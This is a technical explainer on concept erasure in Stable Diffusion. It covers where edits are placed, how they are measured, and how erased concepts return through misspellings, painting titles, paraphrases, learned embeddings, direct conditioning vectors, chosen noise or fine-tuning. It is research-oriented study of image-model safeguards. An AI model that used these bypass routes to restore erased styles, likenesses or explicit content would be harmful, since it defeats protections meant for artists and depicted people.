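# Where a Concept Is Erased in an Image Generator, and How Easily the Erasure Is Bypassed

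## How a text-to-image model works and where it can be edited

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a kind of object, a painter's style or a person's face. The generators discussed here are text-to-image diffusion models, neural networks that turn random noise, step by step, into a picture that fits a written prompt. The standard test model is Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022. Researchers still use this old model because so many earlier results exist for comparison. *VisualErase* and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, both from October 2026, run their experiments on it.

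A successful erasure stops a model from producing the target concept and leaves it drawing everything else as before. A bypass is any input or procedure that makes the erased model produce the concept again. Whether a bypass works depends heavily on which part of the model the edit changed.

### Why developers edit instead of retraining

The obvious alternative is to delete the concept's images from the training data and train again. That is expensive. CompVis, the academic group that released Stable Diffusion, puts the training of the first version at 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The group used 256 of them, so the figure works out at about 24 days of continuous running. (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, attach the same number to Stable Diffusion 2.0. The order of magnitude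 is what matters here.)

Editing a model takes very little computing time compared with training one. The method in *Empty SPACE* (2026) removes concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in under 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Older methods are slower. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reproduces timings for erasing ten concepts on a single processor, in which MACE takes about nine minutes, Concept Ablation just under three hours, and SPM around twenty hours. Even twenty hours is thousands of times less than a training run, and a developer can repeat the edit whenever a new problem appears.

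Filtering the training data also works less well than one might expect. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data from which it had filtered explicit images. When Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0, a nudity detector flagged 796 outputs from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, so filtering cut the number by only about half. Users also complained that image quality had suffered. An art style is even harder to filter out, because the model may have learned it from a large and unknown set of pictures.

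*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes concept erasure from machine unlearning. Unlearning tries to cancel the influence of particular training examples, while erasure targets what the model can express, regardless of which data taught it. Retraining without the concept has one advantage over erasure, because a network that never saw a concept has no knowledge of it to recover, whereas an erased model could originally draw it.

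### One prompt, from words to picture

Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 one component at a time, using the prompt "A picture of a puppy" as its example.

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a dictionary of 49,408 entries. "Puppy" is number 6829. The tokenizer then pads the sequence with filler to a length of 77. Each token's number selects a row of a table, and that row is the token's word embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds a second vector that marks the token's position.

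These 77 vectors go into the text encoder, here a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder's layers mix information between positions and output 77 new vectors of 768 numbers each. These are the conditioning vectors, and the rest of the system receives nothing else from the prompt. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so when the notebook replaces the word embedding for "puppy" with the one for "cat", the conditioning vectors before that position stay the same, while every vector from that position onward changes, including the filler. A concept is therefore spread across several positions by the time it leaves the encoder.

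The picture begins as a block of 4 × 64 × 64 random numbers. This block is a latent, a compressed image with 48 times fewer numbers than the final 512 × 512 colour picture. The denoiser, a U-Net, estimates the noise in the latent, and a sampler subtracts part of that estimate. This cycle repeats 30 or 50 times in the notebook's examples. A decoder, which receives no text, then expands the latent into pixels.

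Text enters the denoiser through cross-attention, a mechanism that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, built into the U-Net at many layers. Each such layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q f,\quad K=W_K c,\quad V=W_V c$$

Here $f$ is the layer's current representation of the image, $c$ is the conditioning vectors, $d$ is the length of a key, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. Each patch of the image yields a query (a row of $Q$), which the layer scores against a key for each of the 77 text positions. The softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the patch receives the average of the values $V$ under those weights. Roughly, the keys determine where in the image a word has its effect, and the values determine what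 the effect is. The prompt affects the image only through $W_K$ and $W_V$, which are called the cross-attention projections.

### The training loss and the guidance rule

Training teaches the denoiser to recognise noise. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $z$ is the latent of a training image, $c$ holds the conditioning vectors of its caption, $\epsilon$ is a sample of random Gaussian noise, and $t$ is a timestep that sets how much of that noise to mix in. The mixture is $z_t$. The denoiser, with weights $\theta$, makes the guess $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, and the double bars with the raised 2 give the squared distance between the guess and the true noise. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, noise samples and timesteps. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoiser.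 Stable Diffusion 1.4 departs from this and keeps CLIP fixed, so its encoder is a stock part that exists independently of the image model.

A denoiser with this training follows prompts only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt's conditioning vectors $c$ and once with $c_\varnothing$, the conditioning vectors of the null text, which is the empty prompt. The sampler then uses

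$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\varnothing)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\varnothing)\right]$$

The bracket is the prompted prediction minus the unprompted (null-text) one, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ multiplies this difference. With $\alpha=1$ the null-text terms cancel and there is no guidance; the notebook uses 7.5 or 8. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one, with $\alpha=1+w$. For version 1.4, CompVis dropped the caption from 10 percent of training examples so that the model would also learn to predict without a prompt.

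The null text goes through the encoder and the cross-attention projections like any other prompt. Its prediction is used in every guided image, so an erasure edit that changes that prediction affects all of them. Because some captions are dropped during training, the denoiser can also generate images without any text prompt.

### Where an edit can sit

The earliest place to edit the model is the word-embedding table. Overwriting the row for "puppy" affects every prompt that contains that token and no others, so a prompt that uses "dog" instead is unaffected.

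The encoder layers are the next place to edit. An edit here can catch many phrasings of a concept at once, because the encoder gives different wordings similar representations. The HiRM method from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) changes only the early layers, which keeps training time and memory use low. Kim and Qi (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that an edited CLIP encoder can also be used in any other image model that uses CLIP. However, anyone who has the model's weights can remove the edited encoder just as easily as the developer added it.

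Text influences the image through the cross-attention projections, and edits often target them. Closed-form edits, which compute weight changes directly from a formula, are usually made there because the projections are small matrices with a simple function. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* trains only these projections.

The rest of the denoiser is large and consists of self-attention, which shares information between parts of the image, and the convolutional and linear layers. Gandikota and colleagues call cross-attention "a gateway to the prompt" and argue that the other weights help to form a concept even when the prompt does not name it. They compare two similar pictures of cars, one generated from a prompt containing the word "car" and the other from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributes to the car's features only when the prompt includes the word, while self-attention contributes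 in both cases. This comparison is only suggestive because it uses one pair of heatmaps from a single block of the network, but Gandikota and colleagues also support the idea with experiments on edited models. Some edits change both cross-attention and other weights. For styles and celebrities, *VisualErase* updates every self-attention and cross-attention matrix in the U-Net, a total of 93.5 million parameters.

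Finally, a developer can change the guidance rule without changing the weights. The simplest way is a negative prompt, which replaces the null text with the unwanted concept so that guidance pushes away from it. Its weakness is that if the user's prompt equals the negative prompt, the bracketed term in the guidance formula is zero, and the sampler uses the ordinary unguided prediction for the concept it should avoid. Safe Latent Diffusion is a more elaborate method that adds a separate safety term, which varies from step to step. Both methods are part of the sampling code, so anyone who runs that code can remove them.

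### Where a user can intervene

Most people can use the model only by typing a prompt. That prompt may be a paraphrase or an adversarial prompt, which consists of real tokens that a search procedure has picked because they bring the concept back. Running the search may require more access than a text box provides. *TEA* (2026) distinguishes black-box attackers, who have no access to the model and rely on clever wording or on prompts found elsewhere that also work on it, from white-box attackers, who have the full model and can optimise against it.

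At the next stage of the model, a user can supply a word embedding that doesn't correspond to any word. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion to teach a model new objects from three to five pictures. The method finds such an embedding without changing the model's weights. Finding an embedding requires access to the weights and a fair amount of computing, but using one takes much less, since it is a small file and hobbyists share libraries of them. On a hosted service, this route is open only if the service accepts such files.

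A learned embedding still passes through the text encoder. It replaces a row of the embedding table at the encoder's entrance, then goes through every encoder layer together with the ordinary words beside it. To bypass the encoder, a user has to pass conditioning vectors directly to the denoiser. The notebook does this harmlessly when it averages the encoder's outputs for "A mouse" and "A leopard" and generates an image from the result. The averaged vectors came from CLIP outputs, but nothing in the denoiser checks where its input came from. Bypassing the encoder requires control over the running code, which in practice means having downloaded the weights.

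The sampler can also start from an existing picture with some noise added, instead of pure noise, and carry out only the later steps. In the notebook, a photograph of a macaw keeps some of its colours and structure after being noised and then denoised under a prompt about a dancer. Hosted services can offer this as image upload. Choosing the exact starting noise requires control of the sampler. *TINA* (2026) reports that a suitable choice makes models regenerate an erased concept under an empty prompt.

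Finally, a user with the weights can change them. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, assumed an attacker with the erased model, example images and decent hardware. They ruled out any change to the weights because fine-tuning on enough pictures of the concept would trivially restore it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that even ordinary fine-tuning, such as adding a pet or a style to a model, can unintentionally weaken or reverse an erasure.

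| What the user supplies | Access needed | Embedding table | Encoder layers | Cross-attention projections | Rest of denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt | Text box | Used | Used | Used | Used |
| A word embedding | Ability to load or insert a vector | Skipped for that word | Used | Used | Used |
| Conditioning vectors | Control of the running code | Skipped | Skipped | Used | Used |
| Starting noise, with null text | Control of the sampler | Null text only | Null text only | Null text only | Used |
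| A partial image, with a prompt | Image upload | Used by the prompt | Used by the prompt | Used by the prompt | Used |
| New weights | Downloaded weights | Can be replaced | Can be replaced | Can be replaced | Can be replaced |

### What an edit can reach

The table follows from the way the parts connect. Leaving guidance aside, write the whole process as

$$x=F_\rho(z_T,\,Wc),\qquad c=E_\varphi(v)$$

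where $v$ is the sequence of word embeddings, $E_\varphi$ the encoder layers with weights $\varphi$, $W$ all the cross-attention projections together, $z_T$ the starting noise, and $F_\rho$ everything else in the denoiser, with weights $\rho$, run through all its steps and decoded into the image $x$.

An edit can act only on inputs that pass through the edited component. Suppose the developer edits the encoder, changing $\varphi$ to $\varphi'$. A user who supplies $c$ directly gets $F_\rho(z_T, Wc)$, which doesn't depend on the encoder's weights, so the picture is identical to the one the original model would have made. A user who supplies a learned $v$ gets $F_\rho(z_T, WE_{\varphi'}(v))$, which the edit can change.

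Passing a conditioning vector $c$ through the edited matrices is necessary for the edit to affect the picture, but it isn't enough. If the edit changes $W$ to $W'$, the picture changes only if $W'c$ differs from $Wc$. An edit that spares unrelated prompts has to keep the two nearly equal for most conditioning vectors, especially those of the null text, which is used in every guided picture. Text-free generation is therefore almost unaffected by an edited cross-attention layer. A learned embedding can bypass the edit for a related reason, because it may produce a conditioning vector that the edit didn't cover and that the denoiser still turns into the concept. Pham and colleagues suspect that erasure methods in general perform a kind of "input filtering" and leave the model's ability to generate the concept intact.

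Only edits to the rest of the denoiser affect every route in the table except replacing the weights. These edits may remove the concept or only make it harder to reach. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes edits that lower the likelihood of the concept from edits that interfere with the guidance leading the model to it. A test with ordinary prompts cannot distinguish the two.

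### How researchers measure success

The basic measure of erasure is classifier accuracy. Researchers prompt the erased model for the concept, run an image classifier on the results, and report the share it recognises, so a lower score is better. Pham and colleagues used 500 images and ResNet-50, a standard classifier, for ten kinds of object. The result depends partly on how well the unedited model scores. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 77.9 percent over the ten, but it scores 99.3 percent for French horns and 6.4 percent for cassette players, so a score of zero on cassette players is little evidence that the erasure worked. Erasure of styles is harder to judge. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* uses an automatic classifier that chooses among 1,119 artists, while Pham and colleagues asked people to rate resemblance on a five-point scale.

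Attack success rate is the share of bypass attempts that produce an image in which a classifier recognises the erased concept. It is measured for one model under one attack and does not carry over to other attacks, so *VisualErase* reports results for several attacks that use alternative prompts or embeddings and, separately, for one that uses no text. By the argument above, a low rate on the text-based attacks gives little reason to expect a low rate on the text-free one.

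The other measures look for damage. FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. It takes the features that an image-recognition network extracts from each set, summarises them by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

with $r$ for real, $g$ for generated, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024), unedited Stable Diffusion scores 14.64 on 30,000 everyday captions. After Gandikota and colleagues' method has erased garbage trucks, the score is 17.75. After it has erased the tench, a fish, the score is 13.72, nominally better than the original. Nobody should read much into a difference of one point.

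FID is also an average over a broad mix of scenes, so an edit that removed Van Gogh's style and ruined Monet's would barely change it. Researchers therefore also measure accuracy on unrelated concepts by running the same classifier on objects or styles the edit was supposed to leave intact. This catches edits that succeed only by damaging the model. In the extreme case, a generator that returned grey static for every prompt would score perfectly on erasure and resistance to attack. Milder forms of this trade-off are common. Lu and colleagues find a tension between keeping side effects small and withstanding adversarial prompts, so a low attack success rate means little without knowing what else the model can no longer draw.

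## Ablating Concepts: one training objective applied at three locations

In March 2023, three groups published ways to erase a concept from Stable Diffusion, and all three asked which weights to edit. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied one training objective to three different sets of weights, so differences in the results can be attributed to location rather than method. Gandikota and colleagues compared cross-attention with the rest of the denoiser, and *Forget-Me-Not* (2023) found that tuning the whole U-Net tended to break the model in fewer steps than tuning only cross-attention. Kumari and colleagues also tested the word embedding, the source of their best-known result.

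### Overwriting a target with an anchor

Kumari and colleagues have the developer choose an anchor, a broader or similar concept that the model draws instead of the target. The anchor is "cat" for Grumpy Cat, a real cat famous for its scowl, and "painting" for Van Gogh. After a successful edit, a request for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh produces an ordinary painting of olive trees.

The training material comes from the model itself. For Grumpy Cat, the researchers had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the word "cat", generated 1,000 images from them with the unedited model, and then made a second version of each prompt with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat". For a painter, they collected 200 captions close in meaning to "painting" and added the artist's name to each. Every training example therefore has an image $z$ of the anchor, an anchor prompt with conditioning vectors $c$, and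 a target prompt with conditioning vectors $c^*$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{model}}=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,c^*,\epsilon,t}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}\left(\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c)\right)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c^*)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the timestep and $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the term inside as a constant. The denoiser receives the same noisy cat picture twice, once with "a photo of a cat" and once with "a photo of a Grumpy Cat". Training then moves the second prediction towards the first. Without the stop-gradient, the two could meet in the middle, and "cat" would drift towards Grumpy Cat.

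Kumari and colleagues derive this loss from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here, the distributions are those of the original model's images for the anchor prompt and the edited model's images for the target prompt. A diffusion model builds an image in a chain of small steps, so the divergence splits into one term per step. Each step draws from a normal distribution with fixed variance, and the divergence between two such distributions is proportional to the squared distance between their means. Those means depend linearly on the predicted noise, so each term is proportional to the squared difference between two noise predictions.

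In the derivation, a frozen copy of the original model supplies the anchor predictions. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues instead take both predictions from the network they are training, assuming that its behaviour on the anchor hardly changes. In some cases, they also add the ordinary training loss on anchor images. For example, "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so without this loss the edit could damage the anchor concept "cat".

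Ablating Concepts also tested two other objectives. One pairs the target prompt with anchor images and trains on those pairs in the ordinary way, but it learned more slowly and did worse on some targets, notably Nemo, the animated clownfish. The other maximises the training loss on pictures of the target, which gradually turned the generated images into noise and damaged related concepts.

### The three sets of weights

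The embedding edit changes only the text encoder's input word embeddings. Each training prompt looks up only the rows for its own tokens, so only those rows receive a gradient. The cross-attention edit changes only the key and value matrices in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. The full-weight edit changes every parameter of the U-Net but leaves the text encoder unchanged.

Kumari and colleagues picked the learning rate that worked best for each location, which makes the comparison fairer than one shared setting would. Their sample images come from models trained for 100 steps for the cross-attention edit and 200 steps for each of the other two locations. Training for 100 steps took about three minutes on two graphics cards.

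Ablating Concepts tested four "instances", or specific characters and individuals: Grumpy Cat, Snoopy (with "dog" as the anchor), Nemo ("fish") and R2D2 ("robot"). It also tested four styles, those of Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and Greg Rutkowski. For each target, it generated 200 images from ten prompts. It also tested similar concepts that the edit should leave unchanged, such as Persian cats for Grumpy Cat and C-3PO for R2D2.

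Ablating Concepts measures erasure with two CLIP metrics. CLIP Score measures how well an image matches the name of a concept, and CLIP accuracy is the share of images that CLIP places closer to the target than to the anchor. Low values on the target mean successful erasure.

With correctly spelled names, the embedding edit performed at least as well as the cross-attention edit. Kumari and colleagues rate the two "on par" on instances in the conference version of the paper, and rate the embedding edit as similar or better in the extended version. Both edits took effect early in training, and the cross-attention edit did slightly more damage to neighbouring concepts. The published comparison consists mostly of curves averaged over four targets, so the size of these differences is hard to judge.

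For the cross-attention edit, the appendix reports a CLIP Score of 0.639 on Grumpy Cat after its erasure and 0.796 on the neighbouring breeds. The score on Grumpy Cat looks high for an erased concept because a picture of any cat matches the words "Grumpy Cat" fairly well. Garg and Tiwari (2024), in *Unmasking the Veil*, reproduced the general trends for Grumpy Cat and Van Gogh and ran into the same difficulty. When they removed the Starbucks logo from a model's images, the logo visibly disappeared but the score fell only modestly, because CLIP compares the whole image with the whole prompt. They conclude that no threshold on this score can certify an erasure.

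Damage to unrelated images was small. Across the erased models, FID on 30,000 everyday captions averaged 16.99, against 16.35 for the original.

### Why a spelling mistake gets past the embedding edit

The researchers then misspelled the names. Unedited Stable Diffusion still produces the painter's style when given "Van Gough" and the clownfish when given "Nemoo". The model with the edited embedding did too, but the model with edited cross-attention projections did not. Kumari and colleagues conclude that slight misspellings make the embedding edit "easy to circumvent".

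The explanation starts with CLIP's tokenizer, which uses byte-pair encoding, as Keras' *clip tokenizer* documents. This scheme builds its dictionary by repeatedly merging character sequences that often occur together, so common words become single tokens and rarer strings stay in pieces. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) stresses that looking tokens up in the embedding table removes any information about their spelling. Two strings that differ by one letter can therefore select different rows of the table.

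Suppose a name is a single token and the developer overwrites its row. A misspelling of that name splits into two other tokens, whose rows the edit didn't change. The misspelled prompt therefore uses nothing that was edited, so with the same starting noise the edited model produces exactly the same picture as the original.

Real names are less clear-cut, because the misspelling "Van Gough" still contains "Van", whose row the training prompts also reach. That seems not to have mattered much, perhaps because the meaning of "Van Gogh" sits mostly in its last token, as *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) suggests. Other phrases depend more on an earlier token. The same paper examines Unified Concept Editing, a closed-form edit whose official code selects only the last token of a phrase. For "golf ball", the code replaced "ball" but not "golf", and the edited model often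 still drew golf balls. Correcting the choice of token cut the classifier's accuracy on golf balls from 12 to 2 percent.

A misspelled name can still produce the concept only if the encoder layers turn its unfamiliar tokens into something the denoiser treats as Van Gogh. Information in the encoder moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, and Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that this concentrates a concept's information in its last token. The last fragment of a split name can therefore combine what the earlier fragments contribute. CLIP also learned from captions written by ordinary people, who presumably misspelled many names next to the right pictures. This would pull the conditioning vectors of the two spellings together.

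If the vectors do lie close together, a cross-attention edit carries over. Let $c^*$ be the conditioning vector for the correct name, $c^*+\delta$ the one for the misspelling, and $\Delta W$ the change that the edit makes to a projection matrix. The effect on the misspelled name is

$$\Delta W(c^*+\delta)=\Delta W c^*+\Delta W\delta$$

The first term is the correction for the correctly spelled name. When $\delta$ is small, the second term is also small, so the misspelling receives nearly the same correction. An edit to the embedding table does not carry over to misspellings in this way.

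The size of $\delta$ depends on how the wording changes. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, altered 190 search queries and measured how much CLIP's ranking of about a million video frames changed. Typing errors changed the rankings relatively little, while synonyms and paraphrases changed them a great deal. The models they tested are related to the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but don't include it. Still, the pattern fits what Kumari and colleagues saw, and is a reason not to expect the cross-attention edit to handle paraphrases as well as it handled typos.

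Typos aren't always harmless to CLIP. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested standard CLIP on news texts in which an attacker could change one character, chosen to do the most harm. CLIP sorted only 44.5 percent of the texts into the right category. The paper also cites earlier work in which changing one letter turned a word into a different word, and the image model drew a different object. A cross-attention edit may fail on a misspelling that moves the vector far enough, but that misspelling may no longer produce the concept.

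The linearity that helps with typos also applies part of the correction to any concept whose vector lies near the target's. This fits the slightly greater damage that the cross-attention edit did to neighbouring concepts. Kumari and colleagues also show a Monet-style image of a city that came out worse after they erased Van Gogh.

Eight targets are enough to show that an embedding edit can score well on the correct name and fail on a slight misspelling, but too few to estimate how often misspellings work. The lookup table explains why these failures occur. The averages may also hide differences between targets. All eight are distinctive proper names, whereas an ordinary object such as a car has many synonyms and often appears in pictures whose prompts never mention it, so success with Snoopy is weak evidence about cars. The test used only simple misspellings, without searching for those most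 likely to get past the cross-attention edit.

### Memorised images

The full-weight edit did best on a different task. Certain captions make Stable Diffusion reproduce one of its training images almost exactly, and Kumari and colleagues tried to stop this for eight of them. The targets were each caption and three paraphrases that often produced the copy. The anchors, for most captions, were ten paraphrases that seldom did, and the researchers filtered any remaining copies out of the fine-tuning images. They then used a copy-detection network to count how many outputs closely matched the memorised picture.

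The average copying rate fell from 60.1 percent to 0.3 percent. The starting rates ranged from 100 percent for a caption about a video game trailer to 4 percent for a painting of the letter M. The highest rate after editing was 1.5 percent, for a caption naming a Van Gogh café scene. The table of rates covers only the full-weight edit, so the size of its advantage over the other two locations is unclear. One plausible reason for the advantage is that a near-exact copy depends on a fixed arrangement of shapes and colours, which the self-attention and convolutional layers help to form. Kumari and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

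The 0.3 percent figure also applies to captions used to train the edit. When Garg and Tiwari repeated the procedure for a memorised bitcoin image, a vague prompt about the volatility of cryptocurrency investments still produced the image.

### "Starry Night" without the painter's name

Kumari and colleagues found a similar gap in their style edits. After they erased Van Gogh, the model still generated *The Starry Night* when the prompt gave the painting's title without the artist's name. All ten prompts in their Van Gogh test contain his name, so the main scores could not have measured this. The title shares no tokens with the name, and its conditioning vectors may be far enough from those for "Van Gogh" that the correction barely affects them.

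A second edit that targeted the title removed *The Starry Night*, but this approach only works for titles someone has thought to check. *Ablating Concepts* also tests a variant of the loss, derived from the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, that trains on noisy pictures of the target instead of the anchor. In the paper's samples, this variant removed the painting without a separate edit, perhaps because the model was now trained on images that already looked like Van Gogh's. The variant was slightly better for styles overall but worse for instances, where it did more damage to neighbouring concepts.

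Painting titles don't always bring back an erased style. Garg and Tiwari prompted their own Van Gogh-erased model with the titles of his café terrace and sunflower paintings, and his style did not return. A detailed description of R2D2 without the name also failed to bring the robot back. They show only a handful of images, so the disagreement may depend on how strongly the original model associates each title with one famous picture. Larger tests of newer methods do find the same weakness. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erased models reproduced variants of a concept more often when those variants were further from the original target.

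## Unified Concept Editing: a formula applied to the cross-attention projections

Kumari and colleagues changed the cross-attention projections by training them on pictures. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, get the new matrices straight from a formula. Their method, UCE, needs only a list of names, uses no images and takes less than a minute. Because the whole edit is one explicit expression, anyone can calculate how strongly it acts on a prompt that isn't on the list, and that calculation explains a good deal about paraphrases. (Gandikota was also first author of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, which introduced a fine-tuning method, ESD.)

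### The least-squares problem and its solution

Take one projection matrix $W$, for either keys or values. The developer lists the conditioning vectors $c_i$ of the concepts to erase, in a set $E$, and picks a replacement output $v_i^*$ for each. To erase a painter's style, the replacement is the output that $W$ already gives for a bland substitute such as "art". The developer can also list vectors $c_j$ of concepts to preserve, in a set $P$. The edited matrix $W'$ is the one that minimises

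$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert W'c_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert W'c_j-Wc_j\rVert_2^2$$

The first sum penalises any target whose output differs from its replacement. The second penalises any preserved concept whose output has moved. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives the answer:

$$\sum_{i\in E}(W'c_i-v_i^*)c_i^T+\sum_{j\in P}(W'c_j-Wc_j)c_j^T=0$$

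Collecting the terms that contain $W'$ on one side and multiplying by an inverse yields

$$W'=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^T+\sum_{j\in P}Wc_jc_j^T\Big)M^{-1},\qquad M=\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^T+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^T$$

Subtracting the old matrix, written as $WMM^{-1}$, makes the change easier to read:

$$W'-W=\sum_{i\in E}(v_i^*-Wc_i)\,c_i^TM^{-1}$$

Each target contributes a correction, $v_i^*-Wc_i$, which is the difference between the replacement output and the old one. The row vector $c_i^TM^{-1}$ determines how much of that correction each input receives.

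The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span all 768 dimensions of the conditioning space, which fewer than 768 vectors cannot do. UCE therefore adds 768 artificial preserved directions, one along each coordinate axis. This adds a multiple of the identity matrix to $M$ and pulls every output slightly towards its old value. TIME, an earlier method, is a special case of UCE that preserves only these axes and no named concepts.

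The same calculation runs separately for the key and value matrices of each cross-attention layer, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that it suits any architecture whose cross-attention projections are linear. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) erased 100 celebrities one after another with a newer method and varied which layers it edited. Editing only the low-resolution layers erased the faces effectively, while editing only the middle or high-resolution layers left them in place.

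UCE erases objects very well when prompts request them by name. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, without listing anything to preserve, and the classifier's average accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2 to 2.6 percent. Accuracy on the other nine rose slightly, from 78.2 to 79.8 percent. With the ESD variant that trains everything except cross-attention, accuracy was 12.6 percent on the erased object and 63.2 percent on the others. UCE's worst erasure results were 14.8 percent for garbage trucks and 8.4 percent for churches.

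The formula can also erase many concepts at once, but erasing too many damages unrelated images. In a test with 1,000 artists, the researchers erased some and preserved the rest. FID on everyday captions worsened from 14.49 for the original model to 15.09 after 100 erasures and 72.40 after 500, when the pictures no longer matched their captions well. One likely reason is that an ordinary prompt overlaps slightly with hundreds of artists' names and receives a small correction for each. These corrections all move the prompt towards "art", so they add up instead of cancelling.

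### How much of the correction an unlisted prompt receives

Suppose there is a single target vector $c$ of length one, and that the preserved directions are all orthogonal to it and fill the rest of the space. Then $Mc=c$, so $c^TM^{-1}=c^T$, and for any input $e$ the output changes by

$$W'e-We=(c\cdot e)\,(v^*-Wc)$$

The dot product $c\cdot e$ is the overlap between the input $e$ and the target $c$. If the input is the target, the overlap is 1 and the output becomes exactly $v^*$. If the overlap is 0.1, the output moves by a tenth of the correction.

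A small overlap alone doesn't bring a concept back. The vector for "bicycle" may have almost no overlap with the one for "Van Gogh", and the edited model still draws bicycles. Suppose the second input is $e=0.1c+u$, where $u$ is orthogonal to $c$. Its new output is $Wu+0.1v^*$, so the edit replaces only the small contribution from $c$. The concept returns only if the original model already drew it from $e$, mainly because of $u$. For that to happen, the training captions must have taught the model a second way to request it. *The Starry Night* without the painter's name is probably an example.

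The edited matrix also acts on each of a prompt's 77 conditioning vectors separately. UCE edits only the last token of a name, so even if the edit removes the strongest signal of a concept, other positions can still carry information about it to the denoiser.

Preserving similar concepts makes the edit narrower. In a two-dimensional example, the target is at $c=(1,0)$ and a preserved neighbour is at $p=(0.6,0.8)$. To redirect the target completely and leave the neighbour unchanged, the formula has to scale each input's correction by its dot product with $(1,-0.75)$ instead of with $c$. A paraphrase at $(0.8,0.6)$, between the two, then receives $0.8-0.45$, or 35 percent, of the correction, compared with 80 percent if only directions orthogonal to the target were preserved. Anything a paraphrase shares with both the target and the neighbour no longer counts towards the correction, so protecting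 neighbours also leaves some paraphrases of the target partly unedited.

The artificial axes also weaken the edit. If they add $\lambda$ times the identity to $M$, the edit applies only $n/(n+\lambda)$ of the correction to a target of squared length $n$. The loss is slight for long vectors and a small $\lambda$, but the edit still falls short of the full redirection in the first example.

### Descriptions, subclasses and combinations

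An ordinary prompt can ask for something in many ways that give a vector some distance from the listed one. It may describe the thing without naming it, name a more specific kind, or combine its name with other words. Words before the name change its vector, as "red" does in "a red bird".

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tests such variations systematically. Its benchmark covers 79 everyday objects in 11 superclasses, such as vehicles and furniture. Prompts can specify an object's size, colour and material, each of which has three possible values or can be omitted. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four images per prompt. They then checked what each image contained using CLIP and three models that answer yes-or-no questions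 about pictures.

Erasing an object should remove all of its variants. CLIP detected the target in 92.7 percent of cases with the unedited model and 30.0 percent with the UCE-edited model. The 30.0 percent is far above the 2.6 percent in UCE's own object test, although the two tests used different objects and classifiers as well as different prompts. The edit also did more damage to other concepts. Accuracy on concepts it should have spared fell from 92.2 to 66.9 percent, which was still the best result of the six methods. Models edited to erase "blue couch", for example, could no longer draw a blue chair.

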